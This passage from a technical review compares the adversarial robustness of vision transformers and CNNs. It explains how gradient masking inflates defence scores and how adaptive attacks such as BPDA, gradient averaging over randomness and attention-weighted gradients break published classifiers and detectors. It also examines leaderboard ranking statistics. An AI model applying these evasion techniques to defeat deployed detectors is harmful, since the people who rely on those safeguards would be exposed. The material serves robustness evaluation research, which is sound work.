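The two ResNets score within a point of each other. The dispute comes from the transformer results, and restoring ViT-B's usual augmentation is enough to bring it level with ResNet-50.

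Augmentation does not fully explain Bai and colleagues' result, though. ResNet-50 reached only 47.7 with its best recipe. They also tried distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. A ResNet-50 distilled from DeiT-S scored 45.8, while a DeiT-S distilled from a ResNet-50 scored 50.7, well above that ResNet-50's 44.4. These results are some evidence that the transformer architecture itself gives an advantage on ordinary damage. They found no such advantage against attacks after adversarial training.

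### Three meanings of "the same recipe"

A matched recipe could mean identical settings. This sounds the fairest, but somebody must choose the settings, and the choice can decide the winner. Bai and colleagues' adversarial training runs provide an example, with accuracy under 100-step PGD:

| Recipe | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual CNN recipe: SGD, no strong augmentation | 31.9 | 32.26 with ReLU, 40.27 with GELU |
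| Usual transformer recipe: AdamW, strong augmentation | 40.32, with augmentation phased in | AdamW caused collapse; strong augmentation made training unstable |

The CNN scores eight points higher than the transformer when both use GELU and the CNN training recipe, but only the transformer trains properly with the transformer recipe. Either experiment could be described as a comparison under identical settings. Even Tang and colleagues, who aimed for aligned training, had to let the optimiser differ.

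The line between training recipe and architecture is also unclear. Bai and colleagues treat GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the network and remains there after training. Someone who counted it as architecture could describe the same result as a CNN matching a transformer after adopting one of its components.

Equal tuning effort is another possible meaning. An experimenter could give each architecture the same number of trial runs and the same range of optimisers, augmentations and activations, choose the best setting on separate images, and then test it once. Each model could then have different settings without getting more attempts than the other. But past effort is hard to count. The ResNet recipe came from years of work by many people, and the GELU replacement came from earlier research on adversarial training. Bai and colleagues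 adjusted each model when it did badly, which is close in spirit to this standard, but they did not search equally for both.

Shao and colleagues preferred to compare each model at its best, arguing that one common setting could favour some architectures. But the models they downloaded were at their best only in clean accuracy. Their designers had not tuned them to resist attacks, and sharpness-aware training shows how much more robust ViT-B could have been. Comparing models at their best also favours those trained with the most data and compute, as on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where CNNs trained on millions of synthetic images lead.

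Results for adversarially trained ConvNeXts make the old comparison between ViT and ResNet look less useful. Under the light recipe of Debenedetti and colleagues, ConvNeXt-T beat both XCiT-S12 and DeiT-S, even though they had developed the settings for XCiT. The recipe also improved DeiT-S, so the tie reported by Bai and colleagues doesn't show DeiT-S at its best. These results don't establish that CNNs are more robust in general, since tuning the settings separately for each model might change the order again.

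The evidence supports conclusions about particular trained models better than conclusions about attention. Among the models available in 2021 without adversarial training, a plain ViT was usually a better choice than a ResNet against changes of a fraction of a grey level. For adversarially trained models at 4/255, the evidence gives no reason to prefer transformers as a class. To find out what attention contributes, researchers would need to replace it with convolution in an otherwise unchanged network and tune both versions equally, because a DeiT and a ResNet differ in too many other ways.

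## Why a defence can look stronger than it is

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it may be far too high. The risk of overestimating robustness is greater when a designer adds a filter, a random step or a detector to the network. The addition may disrupt the attack without making the model any harder to fool, in which case the published accuracy is high mostly because the attack failed.

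The best-known cause is gradient masking, where the gradient no longer guides an attack even though successful changes still exist within the budget. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. The designers of all nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven defences relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially under the designers' own threat models. The other two were both forms of adversarial training.

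### Three ways to lose the gradient

Athalye and colleagues speak of obfuscated gradients when the design of a defence necessarily causes the masking, and they found three forms.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains an operation without a useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 doesn't change the code, so the derivative is zero. Where the code does change, it jumps, so there is no derivative. Attackers can get around this with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which replaces the operation with a smooth approximation on the backward pass only. For a filter whose output looks much like its input, such as JPEG compression, the approximation can be the identity function. The attacker then computes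 the gradient at the filtered image and applies it to the unfiltered one. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps. In the cases Athalye and colleagues tried, using the approximation on the forward pass as well made the attack far weaker or useless.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make a random choice at test time. A gradient computed for one choice may mislead the attack when the next choice differs. Here the attacker averages over n random draws r₁ to rₙ at every step, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT):

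∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +1 for 60% of the draws and −1 for the other 40%. An attack that uses a single draw moves the pixel the wrong way 40% of the time. The average of 40 draws has the right sign about 87% of the time, the wrong sign about 7% of the time, and is zero otherwise.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times, which amounts to a very deep network. Some purifiers do this to move an image towards one with high probability under a generative model before it is classified. The attacker can reparameterise the problem by searching over a different variable z and setting x = h(z), with h chosen so that the purifier leaves h(z) unchanged. The attacker can then compute the gradient without differentiating through the long computation.

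| Form | Example | Accuracy the designers reported | After the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Stochastic | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Vanishing or exploding | PixelDefend, a purifier | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the random resizing had called an attack over many more random patterns computationally impossible. Averaging made it practical.

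Reparameterisation worked less well than the other two techniques. For Defense-GAN, a purifier that replaces an image with the nearest output of a generator, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images among the generator's outputs. A perfect purifier would have left these images unchanged, but the real one was imprecise and altered them, so the researchers used BPDA instead. That attack succeeded only 45% of the time, and Defense-GAN is the defence they count as partially broken. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend.

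Masking can make adversarial training less effective because it also blocks the attack used in training. The 30% for thermometer encoding is well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured at the same budget for the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. A ViT can also mask gradients on its own when its softmaxes saturate or underflow, as described earlier.

### Warning signs

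Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
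- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

These checks are easy to run and catch gross failures. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, adversarial images computed on another model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. The third check would have revealed a problem with another defence, a generative classifier tested on handwritten digits. The classifier kept some accuracy under its designers' attacks even with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every digit into the same flat grey.

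Passing the checks for gradient masking is much weaker evidence than failing them. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case of masking, and the checks can easily miss smaller errors. On the adversarially trained DeiT-S of Bai and colleagues, PGD behaved normally, yet accuracy was almost five points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack.

An attack can also optimise the wrong loss without producing these symptoms. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector whose published evaluation had no clear warning signs. The detector adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits shift too much in favour of another class. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and they had even tried PGD with averaging over the noise.

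The detector was really picking up habits of the standard attacks. PGD produces images on which the model is abnormally confident, while the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest sufficient change and so stops abnormally close to the boundary between two classes. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image xₜ from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z again stands for the logits. The altered image then looks as ordinary to the detector as xₜ does. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. Averaging this new loss over the noise brought detection to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects clean images. Averaging had done little for the designers because they had applied it to the wrong objective.

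### Designing an attack for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. By 2020, the designers of nearly every new defence were testing it with an adaptive attack of their own. Tramèr and colleagues picked 13 such defences from three leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of all 13 substantially below the published figures, using only techniques already in the literature. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to theirs.

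The attacker starts by reading the paper and source code to find out which part of the defence stops attacks. A complicated defence may depend on only one or two components, and a direct attack on those is easier to optimise. Otherwise, the attack should include every step from the input pixels to the model's prediction, especially preprocessing.

Tramèr and colleagues also call for a consistent loss, meaning that a higher value always makes for a stronger attack. This can be hard to get right. One of the 13 defences they examined has an ordinary classifier and a separate detector for each class, and it rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives a low score. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. If the classifier now predicts "cat", the attack may use its budget to raise the dog detector's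 score, which the defence won't check.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced this with a targeted loss. For each wrong class t, the attack pushes the classifier until it predicts t by a small margin, then raises only the score of detector t. They ran 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 and kept the best result. With a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything right, and they found no sign of masked gradients in it.

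A good loss still needs a good search. One defence trains several networks to make different mistakes and combines them, and for this one Tramèr and colleagues needed no new loss at all:

| Change to the designers' attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the survivors | 5% |
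| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, so it had converged, yet it still failed on 7% of the images after three runs. A different attack succeeded on all of those. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and moves along the class boundary towards the original. Tramèr and colleagues recommend adding an attack that searches differently from PGD, because attacks similar to PGD tend to fail on the same images.

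An attack that knows the defence should also do much better than one that ignores it. Mixup inference, which blends the input with other pictures before classifying it, failed this check. One adversarially trained model's accuracy fell only from 63.4% under an attack that ignored the blending to about 57% under the designers' adaptive attack. The source code showed that the designers had run PGD several times and averaged the resulting perturbations, most of which failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients within each step, which cut accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same model without the defence.

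### Prompt-tuned transformers

Prompt tuning adapts a large trained ViT to a new task by adding a few learnable tokens, called the prompt, while the network's own weights stay frozen. One stored model can then serve many tasks, each with its own small prompt. In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) combined prompt tuning with standard adversarial training and with its TRADES variant on CIFAR-10. The results looked excellent under the initial attack, but not after they changed the attack.

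| Prompt training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, prompt ignored | 10-step PGD, prompt ignored | 10-step PGD, prompt included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.21 | 78.92 | 87.62 | 1.15 |
| TRADES | 89.79 | 79.65 | 84.87 | 1.01 |

In every column, the attacker changes only the image, but the columns differ in which model's gradient the attack uses. The middle columns use the gradient of the frozen ViT without its prompt, although the prompted model then classifies the attacked image. The last column uses the gradient of the prompted model.

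Two of the warning signs appear here. First, one-step FGSM does more damage than ten-step PGD. Second, in a version of the experiment with prompts in every layer, accuracy was 5.06% under RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted labels, but 90.3% under the PGD attack that ignored the prompt.

Eskandar and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to shattered gradients. That label seems generous to the original test, because the prompted model's gradient was usable and ten ordinary steps along it were enough to break the defence. The test had attacked the bare ViT instead of the prompted model, and the training had the same fault, so the prompt learned to cope with images that fool the bare ViT. Running AutoAttack on the complete model would also have revealed the problem, since it reduced the every-layer version of the prompts from standard adversarial training to 1.7% accuracy.

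Their own method, ADAPT, computes the training attacks through the prompt. One version uses cross-entropy as the adversarial loss, and the other uses KL divergence, which measures how far the clean and attacked predictions differ. Prompt tuning trains 820,000 parameters in each of the prompt-tuned models below, while full fine-tuning trains all 86 million.

| Model | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack | RayS |
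|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, standard adversarial training | 94.84 | 3.04 | 1.70 | 5.06 |
| Prompt, ADAPT with cross-entropy | 79.05 | 38.27 | 19.90 | 43.05 |
| Prompt, ADAPT with KL divergence | 68.43 | 40.21 | 18.05 | 40.09 |
| Full fine-tuning with TRADES | 84.02 | 54.19 | 36.48 | 56.78 |

ADAPT does improve on a prompt that gives almost no protection. But Eskandar and colleagues summarise its robust accuracy as about 40%, and AutoAttack halves that figure. The cross-entropy version passes the black-box check because RayS does less damage than PGD, yet its PGD figure is still almost twice as high as it should be. The prompt can't fully explain the gap, because the fully fine-tuned model also loses nearly 18 points between PGD and AutoAttack. Ten steps of PGD were evidently too weak a test for all of these models.

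A tester needs both AutoAttack and PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, because AutoAttack is not always the stronger attack. On prompts trained with TRADES in the every-layer version, accuracy was 4.2% under AutoAttack and 1.85% under PGD.

### A transformer paired with a CNN

Adversarial images that fool a ViT often fail to fool a CNN, and those that fool a CNN fool a ViT even less often. Kaleel Mahmood, Rigel Mahmood and Marten van Dijk tried to build a defence on this in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*. They paired a large ViT with a large pre-trained CNN from the Big Transfer (BiT) family and picked one of the two at random to classify each input. Neither model was adversarially trained, and each had 0% accuracy under a white-box attack targeting it alone.

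Choosing at random between a ViT and a CNN can look like a promising defence. On ImageNet, images from an iterative attack on the ViT fooled it every time but fooled the CNN only 26.3% of the time. If each model is equally likely to be chosen, the attack succeeds (100 + 26.3)/2 = 63.15% of the time. Robust accuracy would appear to rise from zero to 36.85% without any training.

The calculation assumes that the attacker looks at only one model. Mahmood and colleagues wrote an attack that uses both, the self-attention gradient attack (SAGA). At each step it follows the sign of

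G = α_C ∇L_C + α_V φ ⊙ ∇L_V

where L_C and L_V are the losses of the CNN and the ViT, and the attacker chooses the weights α_C and α_V. The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. The map φ combines the ViT's attention weights across its layers and multiplies them by the image, which concentrates the attack on patches that the ViT relies on.

SAGA succeeded on 74.0% of the images from CIFAR-10, 84.4% from CIFAR-100 and 91.8% from ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is not comparable with most others because the budget was 0.062, nearly four times the usual 4/255. An attack that only added the two gradients did worse on all three datasets, but it lacked both the tuned weights and the attention map, so the comparison can't separate their effects. SAGA's results show that the pair is insecure. Its failure on 26% of the CIFAR-10 images doesn't prove that the pair is partly robust, because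 the attack might have succeeded on some of them with better weights.

The pair did much better against attackers who cannot see the weights. Under RayS, with 10,000 queries per image, it kept 66.5, 73 and 32.1 percentage points more accuracy than a single model on the three datasets. Mahmood and colleagues also tried a transfer attack on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker had all the training data, labelled it by querying the defence, and used it to train a substitute ViT. The pair kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model, and its clean accuracy was 98.2%.

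The RayS result probably makes the pair look more robust than it is. RayS plans each move from the label that the last query returned, but here the ViT and the CNN can give the same image different labels. Tramèr and colleagues point out, in discussing a different random defence, that attacks of this kind do badly against randomness, so their failure is weak evidence of robustness. An attacker could repeat each query and take the most common label, or estimate how often each label appears. The transfer attack is better evidence, but it relied on one substitute model. A stronger version would train a substitute ViT and a substitute CNN and blend their gradients, as SAGA does with those of the real models.

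### ViTGuard and its random mask

A detector for ViTs raises the same problem of randomness in a white-box setting. *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) hides a random half of an image's patches and fills them in with a masked autoencoder trained only on clean images. It then gives the original and rebuilt images to the classifier. One detector measures the distance between their attention maps, and another the distance between their [CLS] vectors. In the joint version, it rejects the image if either distance exceeds a threshold. The idea is that rebuilding a clean image changes little, whereas rebuilding an attacked one removes part of the perturbation and shifts the attention.

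Both detectors worked very well against attacks that were not designed to evade them. For PGD, Sun and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of about 0.98 or higher on all three of their datasets with either detector. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a larger distance than a randomly chosen clean one.

They then wrote an adaptive attack, giving the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, the autoencoder and the detectors. Its loss is

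J_CW + β₁ Σ J_attn + β₂ Σ J_cls

J_CW is the Carlini–Wagner loss, and the other two terms are the attention and [CLS] distances, summed over all transformer blocks. The table shows the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded. The last two columns count only images that also got past the joint detectors, which were set to reject either 1% or 5% of clean images.

| Dataset | No detector | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
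|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 55.8 | 24.3 | 6.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 42.4 | 11.6 | 5.6 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the adaptive attack fails to compromise ViTGuard, but the first column suggests that the attack was weak. The ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack fooled these classifiers on practically every image, leaving them with less than 0.3% accuracy. The adaptive version fooled them on only about half, even before any detector was applied. An attacker must give up some success to evade a detector, but losing half of it points to conflicting terms in the attack's loss function.

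The loss has some faults. It adds up distances from all twelve blocks, but the detectors read only one, the last block for CIFAR-100 and the second for Tiny-ImageNet. Most of the terms therefore constrain the attacker without helping the attack, as in the earlier dog detector example. The loss also keeps lowering distances that are already below the threshold, which no longer helps. Sun and colleagues chose β₁ and β₂ by varying each with the other set to zero, which may miss the best combination.

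The random mask matters most. Sun and colleagues count it in the detector's favour that the random reconstruction makes the attacker's optimisation harder. By the standard of Athalye and colleagues, this is a reason to distrust the result, because a gradient computed with one mask is a noisy estimate of the gradient with the next. The established remedy is to average the gradient over many masks, but Sun and colleagues describe no such averaging.

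ME-Net, one of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, is a close precedent. It drops random pixels from an image, rebuilds the image with a matrix method and classifies the result. Its designers had tested it thoroughly, with BPDA and many random restarts. Restarts don't help much here, because every run still follows gradients computed from one random mask at a time. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 masks at each step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 35% to 15%. Accuracy for the adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that the same network reaches with adversarial training alone.

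ME-Net classifies images and ViTGuard decides whether to reject them, so these numbers don't carry over. ViTGuard should be easier to attack in one respect, because its autoencoder is an ordinary transformer whose derivatives an attacker can use without a stand-in. A proper test would average over masks, target only the block that the detectors use, and stop lowering each distance once it is safely under the threshold. Even without these changes, about 44% of the CIFAR-100 images that fooled the classifier also passed the detectors at a 1% false-alarm rate.

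### Who should write the attack, and when to stop

The designers of a defence are the natural people to attack it first, because they know it best and already have the code running. But they also have the least to gain from breaking it. A broken defence is hard to publish, and designers can easily mistake a bug in their attack for a sign that the defence works. Outsiders have the opposite incentive. Tramèr and colleagues provide strong evidence for this, having broken 13 defences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation by their designers. One design team did not reply to them, and all the others acknowledged that the new attacks worked.

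Outside attackers need the code and trained weights to test a defence. Athalye and colleagues found complete source code for only four of the defences they studied. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all the defences they studied, and they often found the fault by reading it. In one case, the designers' PGD attack lacked the sign function, which made it nearly ineffective when gradients were small.

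No amount of testing can prove an uncertified defence robust, so evaluators have to judge when further searching is unlikely to find a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues stopped attacking the class-by-class detectors when accuracy had fallen to 11% for one version and 37% for another. They reasoned that the defence was simple, with no apparent reason for masked gradients, and that their attack was also simple, so it was less likely to contain bugs or waste its budget. When they applied the standard checks from the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, doubling the steps to 200 and adding ten random restarts, accuracy fell by only one more point.

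A defence that needs a lot of computing tends to get a weaker test, and therefore a better score. Athalye and colleagues reject any artificial limit on the attacker's computing, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust. But evaluators have limited computing themselves. Tramèr and colleagues skipped further runs against Mixup inference because it needed so much computing. They also never tested one adversarially trained form of ME-Net, which would have needed about ten years of processor time to train.

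Automation could reduce the work needed for thorough attacks. AutoAttack needs no tuning, but it applies the same four attacks to every defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents A³, a tool that breaks published adaptive attacks into reusable components and searches for a combination that suits each defence. On 24 defences, A³ found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten models, and did about as well or better on the rest. Tramèr and colleagues had argued a year earlier that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A³ only partly contradicts this, because it automates only part of the process and its components came from human attackers. It also predates AI systems that can read a paper and write code, so it is a poor guide to how much automation is possible now.

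### Why figures from different attacks do not compare

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the true value, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound. If one paper reports 50% under its adaptive attack and another reports 55% under a different one, the second defence may score higher only because its attack was weaker. Four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested on CIFAR-10, all at a budget of 8/255, show how large this effect can be. The first in the table, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the loss change so abruptly that a gradient is valid only over a tiny distance.

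| Defence | Designers' attack | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, adversarially trained | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 50 | 32 |
| Class-by-class detectors used as the classifier | 55 | 37 |
| Mixup inference | about 57 | 43.9 |

The designers' figures differ by at most seven points. After the new attacks the range is almost 44 points, and two defences that had been level are 32 points apart. The right-hand column still does not rank the defences fairly, because the four attacks differ and more effort went into some of them. The detectors may also reject images, which the other defences cannot.

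Giving every defence the same attacker removes one source of unfairness. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) did this for nine defences under a single black-box threat model, and also varied the strength of the attacker. But a shared attack favours any defence that happens to disrupt it. RobustBench avoids some of the worst cases by not accepting defences with random steps or without usable gradients. For these defences, a fair comparison needs a common set of attacks and a serious adaptive attack on each defence, preferably by someone other than its designers. It should count an image as robust only if the image survives every attack.

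## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the ranking of methods

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy often rank models differently, even when every model faces the same strong attack. Any single ranking has to combine the two or ignore one. The ranking also depends on the attack budget and the number of images tested.

### What robustness costs

Suppose each image carries two clues to its class. The object's shape points to the right class 80% of the time, and no permitted attack can change it. A faint texture points to the right class 95% of the time, but a permitted attack can always make it point to a wrong one. A model that follows the texture has 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that follows the shape has 80% for both. The texture is real evidence about the class of unattacked images, so ignoring it lowers clean accuracy.

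Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained the same small CNN three times, changing little except the training budget. He used Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and attacked each version with 20-step PGD from three random starts. The budgets are fractions of the full colour range, so 0.1 is about 25 grey levels.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
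|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points, and doubling the budget lowered it by another 1.6. Robust accuracy at the larger budget rose by 60 points.

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can change with the training data and the method. In the leaderboard results above, better synthetic images raised both accuracies for the same WideResNet on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 with 72.58% clean and 38.83% robust accuracy. The entry directly below it uses a small network to mix the outputs of a ResNet-152 and a WideResNet-70-16. It has 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy, so its clean accuracy is almost 13 points higher and its robust accuracy only 0.11 points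 lower. Low clean accuracy can therefore be a weakness of a particular method, not just a consequence of robustness.

### Thirteen images in 10,000

RobustBench orders its tables by robust accuracy, which sometimes hides a much larger difference in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the XCiT-L12 of Debenedetti and colleagues ranks below a WideResNet-34-20 trained with a form of distillation. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so each hundredth of a point is one image:

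| Measure | XCiT-L12 | WideResNet-34-20 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.73 | 86.03 | XCiT-L12 |
| Robust accuracy | 57.58 | 57.71 | WideResNet |
| Accuracy drop (clean minus robust) | 34.15 | 28.32 | WideResNet |
| Robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy | 62.8 | 67.1 | WideResNet |
| Fooling rate among correctly classified images | 37.2 | 32.9 | WideResNet |
| Average accuracy if half the images are attacked | 74.66 | 71.87 | XCiT-L12 |

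The WideResNet ranks higher because it classifies 13 more images correctly under attack. XCiT-L12 classifies 570 more correctly when there is no attack. If an attacker alters a share q of the images that a model receives, its expected accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

With these figures, the WideResNet does better only if q exceeds 97.8%. Few systems face attacks on nearly every input, but an owner who fears one disastrous error may give attacked images more weight than their share of the inputs.

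The leaderboard also marks XCiT-L12 as using extra data, because of its ImageNet pre-training, while the WideResNet used none. XCiT-L12 may well be the better model to deploy, but its lead in clean accuracy doesn't show that the transformer or its training recipe is the better method.

The accuracy drop, the ratio and the fooling rate all favour the WideResNet partly because its clean accuracy was lower. A classifier that answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 picture would get the best possible score on all three. Its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%, so its drop is zero, its ratio is 100% and its fooling rate is zero. These measures can help to explain a model's score because they separate errors the attacker caused from errors that were already there, but they are unsafe as the only basis for a ranking.

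When each model's fooling rate is calculated over the images that model classified correctly, it equals 100% minus the ratio of robust to clean accuracy, so the two measures rank models identically. Aldahdooh and colleagues instead counted only images that every model classified correctly. With this method, adding one poor classifier removes the images it gets wrong from every model's test, which can change the order of the other models.

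### A smaller drop from a lower start

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, compared two models that answer questions about pictures by how much their accuracy dropped under attack. Both LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision use a ViT to process the picture and a language model to write the answer. The researchers attacked the pictures for 500 questions with PGD and did not change the questions. They concluded that Llama's accuracy dropped less, particularly at larger budgets, although it started lower. The ratios below are calculated from their accuracies.

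| ℓ∞ budget | LLaVA accuracy | Llama accuracy | LLaVA drop | Llama drop | LLaVA ratio | Llama ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 42.8 | | | | |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 92.0 | 84.6 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 90.4 | 77.1 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 | 10.6 | 6.6 | 87.9 | 84.6 |

Llama does better than LLaVA by accuracy drop at 2/255 and 16/255, but worse at 8/255. Its advantage at 2/255 is two questions out of 500. LLaVA does better at all three perturbation sizes by robust accuracy or by ratio.

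Llama's starting accuracy is also doubtful. Meta reports 75.2% on the full set of questions, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their own prompts, image processing or settings explain why they measured a lower figure. They argue that comparing changes in accuracy is still fair, but a drop in percentage points depends on the starting accuracy. If Llama had started at 75.2% and lost the same proportion of its correct answers at 2/255, it would have dropped by 11.6 points, well above LLaVA's 7.0.

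The attack was also probably weak. Llama's accuracy rises from 33.0% to 36.2% when the budget doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, even though the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. At 2/255, PGD took only five steps of half a grey level each. Ordinary image classifiers usually fall close to zero at such budgets, so the small drops in accuracy are poor evidence that either model is robust.

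### How many images a ranking needs

For a random sample of n images and an accuracy p, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The adversarially trained DeiT-S of Bai and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 35.5%. For a result at that level, the margin of error is 3.0 points either way with 1,000 test images, 1.3 points with 5,000, and 0.4 points with 50,000. Halving the margin requires four times as many images. The margin covers only the error from the choice of images. If the attack is too weak, a larger sample narrows the margin but still overestimates robust accuracy.

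For a comparison between two models, the tester can do better by attacking both on the same images and recording the result for each image. Suppose model A survives on 355 of 1,000 images and model B on 385. If the models had faced separate samples, the difference would be 3.0 points with a margin of 4.2, too uncertain to call. But suppose the image-by-image results show that both survive on 335, only A survives on 20 and only B on 50. The 930 images on which they agree say nothing about which is better, and the comparison rests on the other 70. If the models were equally good, a 50 to 20 split would be very unlikely. The margin for the difference falls to

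1.96 · √(70 − 30²/1,000)/1,000

or 1.6 points, and B is clearly ahead. Pairing helps because models tend to fail on the same difficult images. If A and B failed independently, they would disagree on about 467 images and pairing would gain almost nothing.

By this test, the 13-image gap between XCiT-L12 and the WideResNet is distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level only if their results differ on at most 43 of the 10,000 images under attack. Their designs and training are so different that their results almost certainly differ on hundreds, so their robust accuracies are effectively tied. The number of images on which they differ can't be calculated from robust accuracy alone, but anyone can download many of the ranked models through RobustBench's software library and count them.

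A paired test compares two trained models, but training the same network again from a different random seed would give a different model. Showing that one training method is better than another therefore requires several runs of each, and few groups have the compute to do this for adversarial training on ImageNet.

### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench can rank many models under one attack because it restricts which models may enter. A model must have usable gradients from its output back to the input pixels, involve no randomness, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. RobustBench explains that adaptive evaluations are very time-consuming and can't be standardised, but argues that AutoAttack gives accurate estimates without them if the models are simple enough.

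These rules exclude most of the defences in the previous section. Thermometer encoding breaks the gradient rule. Random resizing, ME-Net, ViTGuard and the random choice between a ViT and a CNN break the randomness rule. Defense-GAN breaks the third rule because it searches for the nearest generated image at test time. The rules also exclude some defences with mathematical guarantees, such as those that classify many noisy copies of an image and take a vote. Exclusion means only that AutoAttack is an unsuitable test for a defence, so readers can't use the leaderboard to compare excluded defences with listed ones.

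Meeting the rules doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. In late 2020, RobustBench listed a network with k-Winners Take All activations at 18.50% robust accuracy. The adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced a network of this kind, though perhaps not the same one, to 0.16%.

For such cases Croce and colleagues flag entries whose AutoAttack result may be unreliable, and they invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. The current tables show both the AutoAttack figure and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated. Most of the corrections are tiny. A newer attack called MALT lowered the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-100 WideResNet mentioned above from 38.83% to 38.77%, a difference of six images. One larger exception is the add-on to the leading CIFAR-10 network, which lost more than two points to an attack adapted to it.

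Designers can also easily overfit to a fixed public test without cheating. A designer who tries 50 variants of a defence and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score will select partly for real robustness and partly for whatever makes AutoAttack's four attacks fail. The fixed step counts and losses make scores comparable, but a variant need only defeat those settings to score well. If the designer selects on the test images, part of the winning variant's score will also come from luck with those images. Testing the final design with an adaptive attack and new images, neither used during development, would reveal most of this overfitting.

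### From one budget to a whole curve

RobustBench's budget of 4/255 for ImageNet is a convention, and a model that leads at that budget may trail at 2/255 or 8/255. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy as the budget varies, so it doesn't depend on choosing a single budget. The curve starts at the clean accuracy when the budget is zero and falls as the budget grows.

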